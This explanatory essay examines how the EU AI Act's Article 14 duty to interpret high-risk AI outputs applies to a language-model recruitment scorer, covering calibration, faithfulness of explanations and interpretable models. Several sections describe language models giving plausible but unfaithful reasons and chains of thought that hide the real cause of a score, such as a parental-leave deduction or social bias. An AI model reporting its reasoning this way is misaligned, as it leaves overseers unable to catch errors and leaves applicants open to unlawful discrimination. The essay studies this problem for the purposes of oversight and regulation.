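# The EU AI Act duty to interpret system outputs and the faithfulness of AI explanations

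## What the duty says and why false explanations are a problem for it

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. It bans a few practices, requires disclosure for some systems such as chatbots, and imposes no duties on most systems. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* repeats an estimate, made at the time of the original proposal, that 85% of AI systems would be in this last group. The strictest requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, which include software for screening job applicants and scoring borrowers. One of these requirements is human oversight. Under Article 14, people must be able to supervise a high-risk AI system while it is in use, which includes being able to interpret its output correctly.

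Many AI systems now supply reasons along with their outputs. A recruitment tool built on a language model (a program trained to continue text) can write a fluent paragraph explaining an applicant's score, but the paragraph may be wrong about what produced it. Someone can read the score and the reasons carefully and still misunderstand how the score was produced. Whether that person has interpreted the output "correctly" depends on what the word means in Article 14.

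### The text of Article 14(4)

The European Commission's *Article 14* page carries the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, and marks no part of it as changed by the amendment that took effect that day. The article begins with a general demand: the design of a high-risk AI system must let people oversee it effectively. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks that remain after the system has met the Act's other requirements. Paragraph 4 then breaks oversight down into five abilities. The system must reach its user in a form that enables the people in charge of oversight, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

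- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- (b) stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system says;
- (c) "to correctly interpret the high-risk AI system's output", to which the Act adds "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available";
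- (d) decide in a given case to leave the system aside, or to override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in the system's operation or bring it to a safe halt, for example with a stop button.

The wording of point (c) alone leaves a good deal open. It introduces the tools and methods with "for example", so it does not make any particular one compulsory. It also refers to those "available", which ties the duty to whatever exists. The Act's definitions in Article 3 do not cover "interpret" or "explanation". Other parts of the Act bear on what the duty requires, notably Article 13 on information for deployers and Article 86 on explanations for affected people, as do a draft standard and official guidance.

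The five abilities also depend on one another. A person who misunderstands an output has poor grounds for overriding it under point (d) and will have trouble recognising an anomaly under point (a). For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a distance, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before the deployer acts on it, except in some police and border uses. No such rule applies to recruitment or credit scoring, where one person's reading of the output may be the only human check.

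### Who owes the duty, and from when

The provider and the deployer share the work of oversight, and the European Commission's *Article 3* page gives their legal definitions. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. The deployer is the person or organisation that uses the system under its own authority. The Act has no title for the people who do the overseeing and refers to them as the natural persons to whom oversight is assigned. "Overseer" is a convenient name for them.

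Point (c) is primarily the provider's responsibility. Article 16(a), as worded on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 16* page, requires providers to ensure that their high-risk AI systems comply with the section of the Act that contains Article 14. They must do so before the system goes on the market. The provider may build oversight measures into the product where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. Article 26(2), on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also follow the instructions for use, but they remain free to organise their own staff and resources to carry out the measures the provider indicates.

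Neither article puts a duty on the overseer personally, so a recruiter who misreads a score does not breach Article 14. The provider may well breach it, however, if its product leaves competent recruiters unable to read its scores correctly.

A system can be high-risk in two ways. Annex I of the Act lists EU product laws, including those on medical devices and toys. According to the *High-risk AI systems* page of the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, AI that serves as a safety component of such a product is high-risk if the product law also requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. Annex III lists eight sensitive areas of use, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. The examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include software that sorts CVs, systems that score exams, credit scoring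 that can deny someone a loan, and AI in robot-assisted surgery.

None of these systems has to meet Article 14 yet. The requirements for Annex III uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were running late, and in July 2026 the EU postponed them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets the start dates at 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, including recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

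The amended Act applies to a high-risk AI system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A system counts as on the market from when the first unit of its type and model went on sale. An employer could therefore still be using a recruitment system in 2029 that Article 14 does not cover. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The exemption may not last long for products built on language models, since a provider that replaces the underlying model with a newer one has arguably changed the design significantly.

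### An applicant who scores 62

Suppose an employer receives several hundred applications for a data analyst job. It uses a recruitment system bought from a software company, which built the system on another firm's language model. The system gives each applicant a score out of 100 and a paragraph of reasons. One applicant gets 62, and the paragraph gives limited project experience as the reason. A recruiter has to decide whether to interview this applicant. The software company is the provider, the employer is the deployer, and the recruiter is the overseer appointed by the employer.

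The Act clearly covers systems like this one. The European Commission's *Employment* page describes a tool that scores and ranks candidates for recruiters, who remain free to review or override the result. The tool is still high-risk because its scores are a primary input to the decision. A program that only checks a professional register and returns "confirmed" or "not confirmed" is not high-risk, because it performs a narrow procedural task.

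*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026), written by academics and staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, describes how such systems typically work. The software first extracts structured information from the CV and the job description, then turns both into vectors, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. It scores the applicant either by measuring how close the two vectors are or by asking a language model for a recommendation. It then ranks the applicants and produces a shortlist, and recruiters make the final decision.

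The recruiter might want to know what the 62 means, which depends on how the system produces it. A score that comes from comparing vectors measures how closely the CV resembles the job description, so a well-qualified applicant who uses unusual vocabulary could score low. A score that a language model writes directly has no built-in scale. It represents the share of requirements met, a rank among the applicants or the chance of doing well in the job only if the provider has designed and checked it to do so. The recruiter also needs to know whether a 62 is meaningfully different from a 65. Good documentation can answer most of these questions.

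The recruiter might also want to know whether the score is reliable. The same CV might score 62 on Monday and 71 on Tuesday, or the system might do well with recent graduates and badly with people changing careers. The recruiter can't tell this from a single case and would need results from many applicants, ideally compared with how they later performed at interview or at work.

The recruiter might also want to know whether limited project experience really drove the score. Documentation about the scale doesn't show this. Neither do accuracy figures, because a system can be right about most applicants and still give the wrong reason for every score. To find out, somebody has to investigate what affected this score, for example by changing the CV and running the system again.

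The provider may not be able to help much. Punzi and colleagues chose a recruitment system with a third-party language model because they regard it as the hardest case for compliance. The company that builds the recruitment product is legally responsible, but the technical information may be held by the firm that trained the model and keeps its workings secret. The deployer may then lack that information too, and Punzi and colleagues argue that it may struggle to maintain meaningful oversight as a result.

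### The kinds of explanation an overseer may see

In the broad sense, an explanation is any account of why the system produced a given output, whoever or whatever supplies it. Four kinds are common, and they arise in quite different ways.

A feature attribution gives each feature of the input a number for its contribution to the output. In one widespread form the contributions add up. If the average applicant scores 58, an attribution for our applicant might credit 11 points to a relevant degree and 6 to length of employment and deduct 13 for project experience:

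$$58 + 11 + 6 - 13 = 62$$

Attributions for text often appear as highlighting, with darker shades marking the words that counted for more. Separate software usually calculates the numbers behind the shading, so they are estimates, and a different method may give different ones.

A counterfactual is a changed version of the input, used to test whether the output changes. The recruiter could add two projects to the CV, change nothing else and run it through the system again. If the score rises from 62 to 75, project experience made a difference for this applicant, while an unchanged score shows only that those two projects made none. Some products give the user the result as a sentence, such as "with two more projects, this applicant would have scored 75".

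A self-explanation is an explanation that a language model writes about its own output, such as the paragraph about limited project experience. A language model produces text piece by piece, each piece depending on the text so far. When the score comes before the reasons, that text already includes the CV and the number 62, and the most likely continuation is a sensible reason why someone with this CV might get a 62. That reason may match what produced the number, but this isn't guaranteed, because writing the paragraph does not require the model to look up the calculation behind the score.

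A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. The model might go through the applicant's degree, jobs and projects and only then write 62. Because the reasoning comes before the score, it can influence the score, so there is more reason to think it describes what happened than an explanation written afterward. But the model still has the CV as input, and something in it can affect the score without appearing in the reasoning.

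### Faithfulness and plausibility

Researchers judge explanations by two easily confused standards, faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what drove the output. Plausibility is the degree to which it convinces a human reader, whether or not it is faithful. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of research on large AI models, makes the same distinction. It describes plausible explanations as seeming logical and coherent to their audience, and faithful explanations as accurately representing the model's internal workings.

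Definitions of faithfulness vary in strictness. Matton (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, compares the factors that an explanation implies were influential with those that actually were. If the paragraph cites only project experience, but the score also depended on a gap in employment, the two sets differ and the explanation is partly unfaithful. This standard is fairly modest, since an explanation could meet it by listing all the right factors without describing how the model combined them. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) is stricter and requires the explanation to reflect the model's underlying reasoning process. Nobody can observe that process directly, so researchers rely on indirect measures, which can lead to different conclusions about faithfulness across tasks and models.

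"Faithful" has another meaning in the field, which is especially confusing in recruitment. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes faithfulness to the input, where the output reflects the material the user supplied, from faithfulness to the model's internal decision process. The paragraph about our applicant can be faithful to the input without being faithful to the decision process. The applicant may have little project experience, as the CV shows, but that may not have affected the score.

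Suppose the CV shows a single project and a two-year break for parental leave. Adding more projects leaves the score at 62, but removing the break raises it to 78. The paragraph is then plausible but unfaithful. A conscientious recruiter checks it against the CV, finds only one project and agrees with the system. The recruiter has tested a claim about the applicant, but the fault is in the system, which lowers the scores of people who took parental leave. That may well be unlawful discrimination, and it is the sort of risk to fundamental rights that oversight is meant to catch. Without the paragraph, the recruiter might have wondered about the 62 and looked further.

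An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. If the CV scored low because its two-column layout caused the software to scramble the text, an explanation saying so would be faithful, but many recruiters would find it absurd. It would also be the most useful explanation they could get, because it would reveal a malfunction. A provider that chose explanations by user satisfaction would tend to reject it.

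Matton found such cases on a test of social bias, where language models gave explanations that hid the influence of that bias on their answers. False explanations also leave unsolved a problem the Act was meant to address. In its overview, the European Commission justifies the rules partly by saying that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged, for instance in hiring. A false but convincing explanation leaves the real reason unknown while leading the overseer to believe it is known.

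The recruiter may still have interpreted the output correctly, because a wrong reason can accompany a good score. If the provider has shown that applicants with scores in the low 60s do well at interview about a third of the time, and that this holds for people with career breaks too, then a recruiter who treats the 62 accordingly has understood something true and useful about it, despite being wrong about its cause. The Act's definition of an AI system also counts "content" as an output, alongside predictions and recommendations. The paragraph of reasons is content that the system produced, so it is arguably part of the output that overseers must be able to interpret. Interpreting it correctly might then mean knowing that it is a guess at the cause and that the score may have a different one.

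The answer for this recruiter depends on which of four views of the duty we take. On the reliance view, interpreting an output correctly means knowing what it means and how far to rely on it. On the process view, correct interpretation requires a true account of how the system produced the output. On the prediction view, an explanation is good enough if it helps the overseer predict what the system will do, for instance how it would score the same applicant without the career break. On the sceptical view, nobody can count on overseers to interpret outputs correctly, whatever information they get from the system.

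## The view that overseers need to know what an output means and how far to rely on it

On the reliance view, the recruiter needs to know what the score of 62 estimates, how often similar scores turn out right, and for which applicants they tend to be wrong. The recruiter can interpret the score correctly without knowing what produced it. Most of the arguments for this view come from medicine, where doctors had begun to receive diagnoses from programs whose workings nobody could follow. These arguments mainly concern when a doctor may trust such a diagnosis, so applying them to Article 14 and to recruitment is a further step.

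### From drugs to instruments

Aspirin was a standard painkiller for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and psychiatrists still prescribe lithium without being sure why it stabilises mood. They can do so responsibly because trials and long experience have shown whom the drug helps and at what dose. Relying on a convincing mechanism without trials has sometimes served patients worse. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it did not. *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023), a paper on machine learning in health care, argues that an opaque model, like an opaque drug, is acceptable once somebody has established that it is reliable and benefits patients.

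Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give this position a philosophical basis, which they call computational reliabilism. On this view, people have good grounds for believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if they can't describe the process. One of their examples is a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. Evidence of its reliability can come from checks against known solutions and experimental data, tests of whether its results are artefacts of the model, its record in earlier use, and expert judgement. Durán and Jongsma also point out that doctors operate MRI scanners without fully understanding them, and remain responsible for how they use them.

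A nurse who reads 39.2 degrees on a thermometer needs to know the scale, the margin of error, and that armpit readings run lower than oral ones. Knowing how the sensor turns heat into an electrical signal would not help the nurse interpret the number.

Durán and Jongsma also argue against relying on explanations instead. Suppose a second program shows the recruiter which parts of the CV drove the score. The recruiter then needs a reason to believe that this display matches the scoring model, and if the second program is opaque too, the same problem arises with it. Comparing scores with how applicants later performed doesn't require trusting a second program. Durán and Jongsma still count transparency among the things that can support a claim of reliability.

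Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, make a more practical case. They describe how existing explanation techniques fail and can mislead decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous validation, both internal and external (on data from elsewhere), as a more direct way to get what people usually want from explanations, and they caution against requiring explainability of models in clinical use. But they recommend this "in the absence of suitable explainability methods". Dependable explanations of single cases would weaken their argument, but the reliabilist argument would still stand.

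Some readings of the AI Act fit this view. *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act* argues that the Act, as proposed, neither required explainable AI nor banned black-box systems, and relied on documentation and human oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) reads points (a) and (c) of Article 14(4) as requiring overseers to understand the system's limitations, though not necessarily all its details. By contrast, *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) argues that understanding a particular output generally requires an explanation of that output.

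### Why "suitable" may mean one chance in three

Suppose the recruitment system simply marks each applicant "suitable" or "not suitable". A thousand people apply, and 50 of them really are suitable. The documentation gives a sensitivity of 90%, which means that the system flags 90% of the suitable applicants. It also gives a specificity of 90%, which means that the system correctly leaves 90% of the unsuitable applicants unflagged. The results are then:

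| | Actually suitable | Actually unsuitable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked "suitable" | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Marked "not suitable" | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 140 people the system flags, 45 are suitable, or 32%. The same figure comes from Bayes' rule, which combines the error rates with the share of suitable people in the pool:

$$P(\text{suitable} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.95} \approx 0.32$$

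If the documentation says that the model flags 90% of suitable applicants, a recruiter may wrongly conclude that a flagged applicant has a 90% chance of being suitable. This mistake comes from overlooking how few suitable people applied, so even a complete and true account of how the model weighs degrees and projects would not correct it, though one sentence in the manual could.

The figure also changes with the share of applicants who are suitable. If 300 of the 1,000 were suitable, the same system would flag 270 of them and 70 others, so 79% of flagged applicants would be suitable. The provider therefore can't give one figure for every employer. It could supply a table of figures for different shares, but each employer would still have to estimate its own share.

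### Calibration and error rates by group

For a system that gives a probability instead of a label, the equivalent question is whether the probabilities are calibrated. Among applicants who receive a 30% chance of being suitable, about 30% should turn out to be suitable, and likewise for every other value:

$$P(\text{suitable} \mid \text{score} = s) = s$$

A table of observed results can serve the same purpose for a score such as our applicant's 62. The recruiter can see from it that about a third of applicants with such scores do well at interview.

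Good calibration alone doesn't make a system useful. In the pool with 50 suitable people, a system that gave all 1,000 applicants a 5% chance of being suitable would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help a recruiter choose between them. The provider also has to show how well the scores separate suitable from unsuitable people. Statisticians call this discrimination, which in this sense doesn't mean unfair treatment. *Artificial intelligence for pneumonia diagnosis*, a review of medical systems, recommends consistent reporting of both calibration and discrimination, along with results that matter clinically.

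Averages can also hide large differences between groups. Suppose that 10 of the 50 suitable applicants have taken parental leave, and the system flags 6 of them and 39 of the other 40. Its overall sensitivity is still 90% (45 out of 50), but it is 60% for the applicants who took leave and 97.5% for the others. Ten people are too few to estimate their group's sensitivity precisely, because 6 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to just over 80%. The provider would need to pool results from many employers.

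A flag can mean different things for different groups even when the error rates are equal. Suppose sensitivity and specificity are 90% for both graduates and career changers, but 10% of the graduates are suitable and only 5% of the career changers are. A flagged graduate has a 50% chance of being suitable, while a flagged career changer has a 32% chance. A recruiter who applies one figure to both groups will misjudge at least one of them.

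The recruiter also has to know what the system predicts. In one medical case, a neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment lowered their death rate. The network was right about deaths under existing care, but a doctor who used it to decide whom to send home could have killed people. The researchers took the case as a reason to prefer models they could inspect. On the reliance view, the remedy is to state what the number predicts and to restrict the system to uses for which it has been tested. A recruitment system that learned from past hiring decisions may likewise predict whom the employer would have hired rather than who would do the job well.

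### What a provider would have to supply

For a recruitment system, the reliance view implies fairly demanding documentation. It would include:

- what the score estimates, and whether "suitable" means a good interview, a job offer or good performance at work;
- a table of results for each range of scores, with the number of applicants behind each figure;
- both kinds of error rate, overall and for relevant groups;
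- how much the score changes when the same CV goes through the system again;
- the jobs, countries and kinds of applicant in the tests, and the cases in which the system is likely to be wrong.

According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi said in a 2020 talk that doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for instance because of the population in its training data.

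Some of these figures are hard to obtain. An employer that interviews only flagged applicants learns that 45 are suitable and 95 are not, but it never learns that it turned away 5 suitable people, so nobody can calculate the sensitivity. The provider could persuade employers to interview some unflagged applicants at random, but only 5 of those 860 are suitable, so a sample of 100 would contain fewer than one on average. A usable estimate would take thousands of extra interviews.

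Recruiters may also misunderstand accurate documentation. The editorial *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* treats predictive performance and user comprehension as separate properties, so that evidence for one can't replace evidence for the other. A provider that takes the reliance view seriously would give recruiters the table and test whether they conclude "one in three" from it.

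### Where the comparison with instruments breaks down

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, accepts that scientists can have good grounds for relying on deep learning, but argues that these differ from their grounds for relying on instruments. In a Geiger counter, radiation sets off an electrical charge in a tube of gas, so a physical process connects the reading to the radiation. Such a connection is why Galileo could use and improve telescopes without a theory of how lenses bend light. No such process connects a CV score to an applicant's suitability. Computer simulations also lack a physical connection, but their builders know which principles they apply and when those principles hold, and nobody knows this about a deep learning model.

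That leaves the model's test results, which Duede considers insufficient on their own. Models that do equally well in tests can behave very differently in use, and unusual cases may be more common in the world than in the test data. Unlike a thermometer, which will work in Leipzig if it works in Lyon, a recruitment system that did well with French graduates may do badly with experienced German engineers, and its scores will look just as precise. This objection limits the reliance view without refuting it. Validated figures hold for conditions like those of the test, and the provider has to renew them when the applicants or the underlying model change.

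The philosopher Paul Humphreys raised a different problem by arguing that a few very serious errors can make a system unreliable even if they barely affect its error rate. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) tries to answer him. One of Durán's examples is NarxCare, a program that wrongly flagged a patient for drug misuse because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. Durán proposes running the system again under similar conditions. If the same error recurs, it is very unlikely to be chance, and somebody should find out which evidence of reliability was inadequate, incorrect or missing. In the NarxCare case, nobody had checked that the system correctly identified whom a drug was for.

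The method would work for the applicant who lost points for parental leave if somebody suspected a problem. Repeated runs would give the same low score, and the missing check would be a comparison of applicants with and without career breaks. But to a recruiter this 62 looks like any other, and the error rates give no reason to run it again. Even good figures for people who took leave wouldn't settle the case. The system might deduct points for leave but also award points for something else that many of these applicants share. The group's results would then look fair, even though an applicant without that other feature lost an interview because of the leave.

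*Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) argues on more general grounds that rigorous clinical validation alone can't prevent a loss of control. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* describes one way this could happen. A model might remain acceptably accurate in a new setting while relying on different features.

Supporters of the reliance view can give this work to auditors, who could run thousands of CVs with and without a career break and compare the scores. Ghassemi made a similar division in the talk, recommending explanations for auditing and monitoring systems. This is sensible, but supporters who accept it concede that somebody has to investigate what drives the scores. The reliance view then holds only for the recruiter, who depends on the auditors having looked for the right thing.

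### Systems that supply their own reasons

Unlike a thermometer, which shows only a number, the recruitment system gives a score and a paragraph about limited project experience. The provider may have measured how often the scores are right without checking the paragraphs. If recruiters reject people when the paragraph sounds convincing and interview them when it doesn't, the scores' error rates no longer describe the recruiters' decisions.

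People also have a different basis for trusting those who give reasons. Duede notes that experts' reliability depends on having good reasons for their claims. A recruiter may trust a system that writes like an expert in the same way, although the reasons it gives may not have affected the score. The *Science* article *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) warns that after-the-fact explanations in medicine leave a false impression, which it calls "ersatz understanding" (quoted in HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*).

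Supporters of the reliance view can reply that providers could withhold unreliable reasons or label them. When the model writes its reasons after the score, leaving them out can't affect that score. When it reasons first, removing the reasoning might change the score, so the provider can let the model write the reasoning but hide it from the recruiter.

The paragraph could carry a label stating that it summarises the CV and may not show what drove the score. A more informative label would include a separate error rate for the reasons, for instance by reporting that changing the factor named in the paragraph altered the score in 70 of 100 test cases. With that information, a recruiter could correctly interpret the paragraph even when its stated reasons were false.

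Labels work only if recruiters act on them. Withholding the paragraph avoids that risk, but it leaves recruiters with only the CV and the table, and neither gives them a reason to ask whether parental leave lowered the score.

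## The view that overseers need a true account of how the output was produced

On the process view, a recruiter who has only the CV and a table of past results can't correctly interpret the score of 62, however good the table is, because neither contains a true account of how the system produced that score.

### Right-looking scores on forbidden grounds

The strongest argument for this view comes from outputs that look right. The applicant who lost 16 points for parental leave has only one project, so the recruiter might have left this person off the shortlist anyway, and the table may show that few applicants with such scores do well. Neither check reveals that the points were deducted on a forbidden ground, because both would give the same result if the reason had been legitimate.

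Basing an output on irrelevant information can do harm too. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a neural network for X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which indicates the type of X-ray machine rather than the patient's condition. Such a network could do well at one hospital and badly at another with different equipment, and a doctor who knew only the network's test results would have no warning.

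There is a real risk that language models will rely on forbidden grounds when they screen applicants. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports an audit of 14 models with more than 24,000 paired postings per model. Among OpenAI's models, the gap was 2.12 percentage points in favour of white applicants in 2023 and 0.61 points in favour of Black applicants in 2024, and it had disappeared by 2026. Supporters of the reliance view can fairly reply that this audit found the problem without any explanations. But a two-point gap can arise even if race makes no difference to most applications, so a recruiter can't learn from the audit whether race lowered a particular applicant's score. Removing names may not solve the problem. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) examines bias that enters anonymised CVs through subtle sociocultural markers.

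### Four conditions for a faithful chain of thought

The position paper *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, current version November 2026) says that a faithful explanation of a language model's output must identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they combine. It divides this into four conditions: causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness. Suppose our recruitment system writes a chain of thought that goes through the applicant's degree, two jobs and single project, and ends with 62.

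Causal relevance requires each step in the explanation to have affected the output. If someone replaces "the applicant has completed only one project" with its opposite and the model still outputs 62, the sentence made no difference and doesn't belong in the explanation.

Causal dependence means that the conclusion comes from the stated reasoning and not from something else. Barez and colleagues imagine a geometry problem whose prompt includes a false sum, 5 + 12 + 13 = 32. A model may copy the 32 into its last step without mentioning the source. In recruitment, the file might contain a colleague's note suggesting a score in the low 60s. The model could then write a sensible review of the CV but settle on 62 because of the note.

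A complete chain discloses every critical cause. A chain that correctly describes the effect of project experience but omits the deduction for parental leave is incomplete. Barez and colleagues don't expect a sentence for every internal computation, since an incomplete chain can still be informative about the rest.

Soundness means that the reasoning meets the relevant standards, such as logic or the law. A reasoning chain that includes "two years of parental leave, deduct 16 points" could meet the other three conditions without being sound. Barez and colleagues write that soundness is not a strict requirement, because a model can itself reason badly, but they also call all four conditions jointly necessary, which is not quite consistent. A recruiter would find the chain with the deduction very useful as an explanation, because it reveals the fault in time to reverse the decision. It makes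 more sense to treat soundness as a test of the decision, and the other three conditions as tests of whether the explanation is true.

Barez and colleagues also collect experiments in which chains of thought failed these conditions, and conclude that a chain alone is not enough to explain an output.

### How often researchers rely on the chain

To find out how many researchers assume otherwise, Barez and colleagues took the 1,000 most recent papers up to June 2025 that mentioned chain of thought in their abstracts and had at least eight pages. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sort the papers into five levels based on excerpts. Papers at the lowest level did not claim that the chain explains anything. Papers at the top two levels had a method or safety argument that would fail if the chain did not reflect the model's computation. GPT-4o placed 18.6% of papers in the fourth level and 3.1%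 in the fifth, which gives the headline figure of 21.7%. A further 15.2% presented chains to readers as explanations but did not rely on them for anything else.

The share was higher in two fields where mistakes have serious consequences: 14 of 35 medical papers and 14 of 37 on autonomous systems. In law and finance it was 3 of 13. The monthly figures showed no decline.

The headline figure is probably too high. When the team classified 100 of the papers by hand, they disagreed with GPT-4o's placement of 10 papers in the top two levels. At the reported rate of about 22 in 100, that is nearly half of the papers expected in those levels, although GPT-4o may also have missed some. Most of the disputed papers used chains of thought inside a method without claiming that the chains explained anything. The survey covers researchers, and commercial providers may be more or less careful. Even half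 the reported share would mean roughly one paper in ten depends on an assumption its authors may not have tested.

Barez and colleagues argue that developers should not treat a chain of thought as sufficient for interpretability without further verification. They recommend that developers test its faithfulness rigorously and report the results next to any claim that the chain explains the model, while continuing to use chains for communication and monitoring. A recruitment provider that followed this advice could still show recruiters the paragraph of reasons, but it would have to test a sample of paragraphs first and publish how many failed.

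### How much a true account may leave out

A language model performs billions of calculations to produce a score, and no recruiter could use a list of them. If the process view required one, it would be absurd. Barez and colleagues avoid this by asking only for a correct causal abstraction, an idea that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, develop mathematically. A causal abstraction is a simple model of a complicated system that stays correct when somebody intervenes. If $L$ is the network, $H$ the simple account and $\tau$ the translation from the network's states into the account's terms, then for an application $x$ and any change $c$ that the account covers:

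$$\tau(L_c(x)) = H_c(\tau(x))$$

Changing the network and then simplifying must give the same result as simplifying first and then making the corresponding change in the account.

The account "52 points plus 10 for each project" gives the right score for our applicant, who has one project. It also implies that two more projects would raise the score to 82, but the system still gives 62, so the account is false. The account "78 points, less 16 for the career break" implies that the score without the break would be 78, which is what the system gives. This account is correct about the break even though it leaves out nearly everything the network does. The full test also includes changes inside the network. If researchers found where the network represents the break and altered that representation, the score should change in the same way.

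In practice, researchers settle for approximate abstractions. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) argues that these can be faithful enough for genuine explanation, while *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) describes truly faithful interpretation as an open challenge. Accuracy on average offers little reassurance in recruitment, because an account that is right for 95 applicants in 100 could be wrong about the five who took parental leave.

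Researchers also disagree about when an omission makes an explanation false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to tests that count a chain of thought as unfaithful whenever it omits a hint that changed the answer. A few sentences can't describe everything in a computation spread across a whole network, so a chain may be incomplete without misrepresenting what it does mention. They found that in some settings, models that answered the same question many times usually mentioned the hint at least once. The distinction between incomplete and false explanations is reasonable, but it doesn't help a recruiter who sees only one chain and needs the information it leaves out.

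An account of a decision about one applicant can reasonably leave out whatever would not have changed the decision. If the employer interviews everyone who scores 65 or more, a one-point deduction from our applicant's score is too small to matter, but a 16-point deduction is large enough. Small deductions also need to be considered together, because two deductions of two points each would be harmless separately but would together account for the difference between 62 and 66.

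### Models that are their own explanation

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would rather not explain opaque models. The usual explanation of such a model is a second, simpler model that imitates it. Rudin argues that the imitation can't be perfect, because then nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody can tell which people are affected.

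An imitation can also predict a program's outputs well and still be wrong about their cause. The news organisation ProPublica built a model that included race to approximate COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in such data, so a rule based on race can imitate a program that never uses it. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not use race.

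The alternative is a model simple enough to read. Rudin reproduces this scorecard, which a program called RiskSLIM derived from data, for predicting whether someone released from prison will be arrested within three years:

| Fact about the person | Points |
|---|---|
| At least 2 prior arrests | +1 |
| At least 5 prior arrests | +1 |
| Prior arrests for local ordinance offences | +1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +1 |
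| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

| Total | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

The percentages follow from the total $s$ by a standard formula:

$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s-1)}}$$

Someone released at 22 with three prior arrests, none of them for a local ordinance offence, gets 2 points and a risk of 73.1%. Someone released at 41 with the same record gets 0 points and a risk of 26.9%. Nothing else affects the result, so the card is a complete and true explanation of it.

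A recruitment scorecard could award points for a relevant degree, each programming language and each project. A deduction for parental leave would need its own row, where anyone could see it. A row for "years of uninterrupted employment" would also lower the scores of people who took leave, though less obviously. The card would still be a true account of the score, but it would help only a recruiter who recognised that effect.

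### What simple models cost in accuracy

Rudin rejects the common belief that a readable model must be less accurate, at least for tables of data with meaningful columns. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules using only age, sex and number of past offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 entries per person. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain at least one mistake. Rudin also argues that good simple models should be common, because many different models usually fit a limited data set about equally well, and a large enough collection of them will probably include a simple one.

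Later comparisons mostly tested additive models, which calculate a separate contribution for each column and add them up. Each contribution can follow a curve, so these models are more flexible than a scorecard. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026) compared seven additive models with seven common alternatives on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

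*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) reports less favourable results. It ranks 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets using Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. A leading additive model, the Explainable Boosting Machine, scored 1292 at its best setting, compared with 1000 for a basic random forest and 919 for simple linear models. The top model, a neural network, scored 1569, which implies it would beat the additive model on about 83% of datasets. However, the size of the difference in error matters more than how often a model wins. On average, the best method for each dataset had an error 14.4% lower than the additive model's and 6.4% lower than the top network's.

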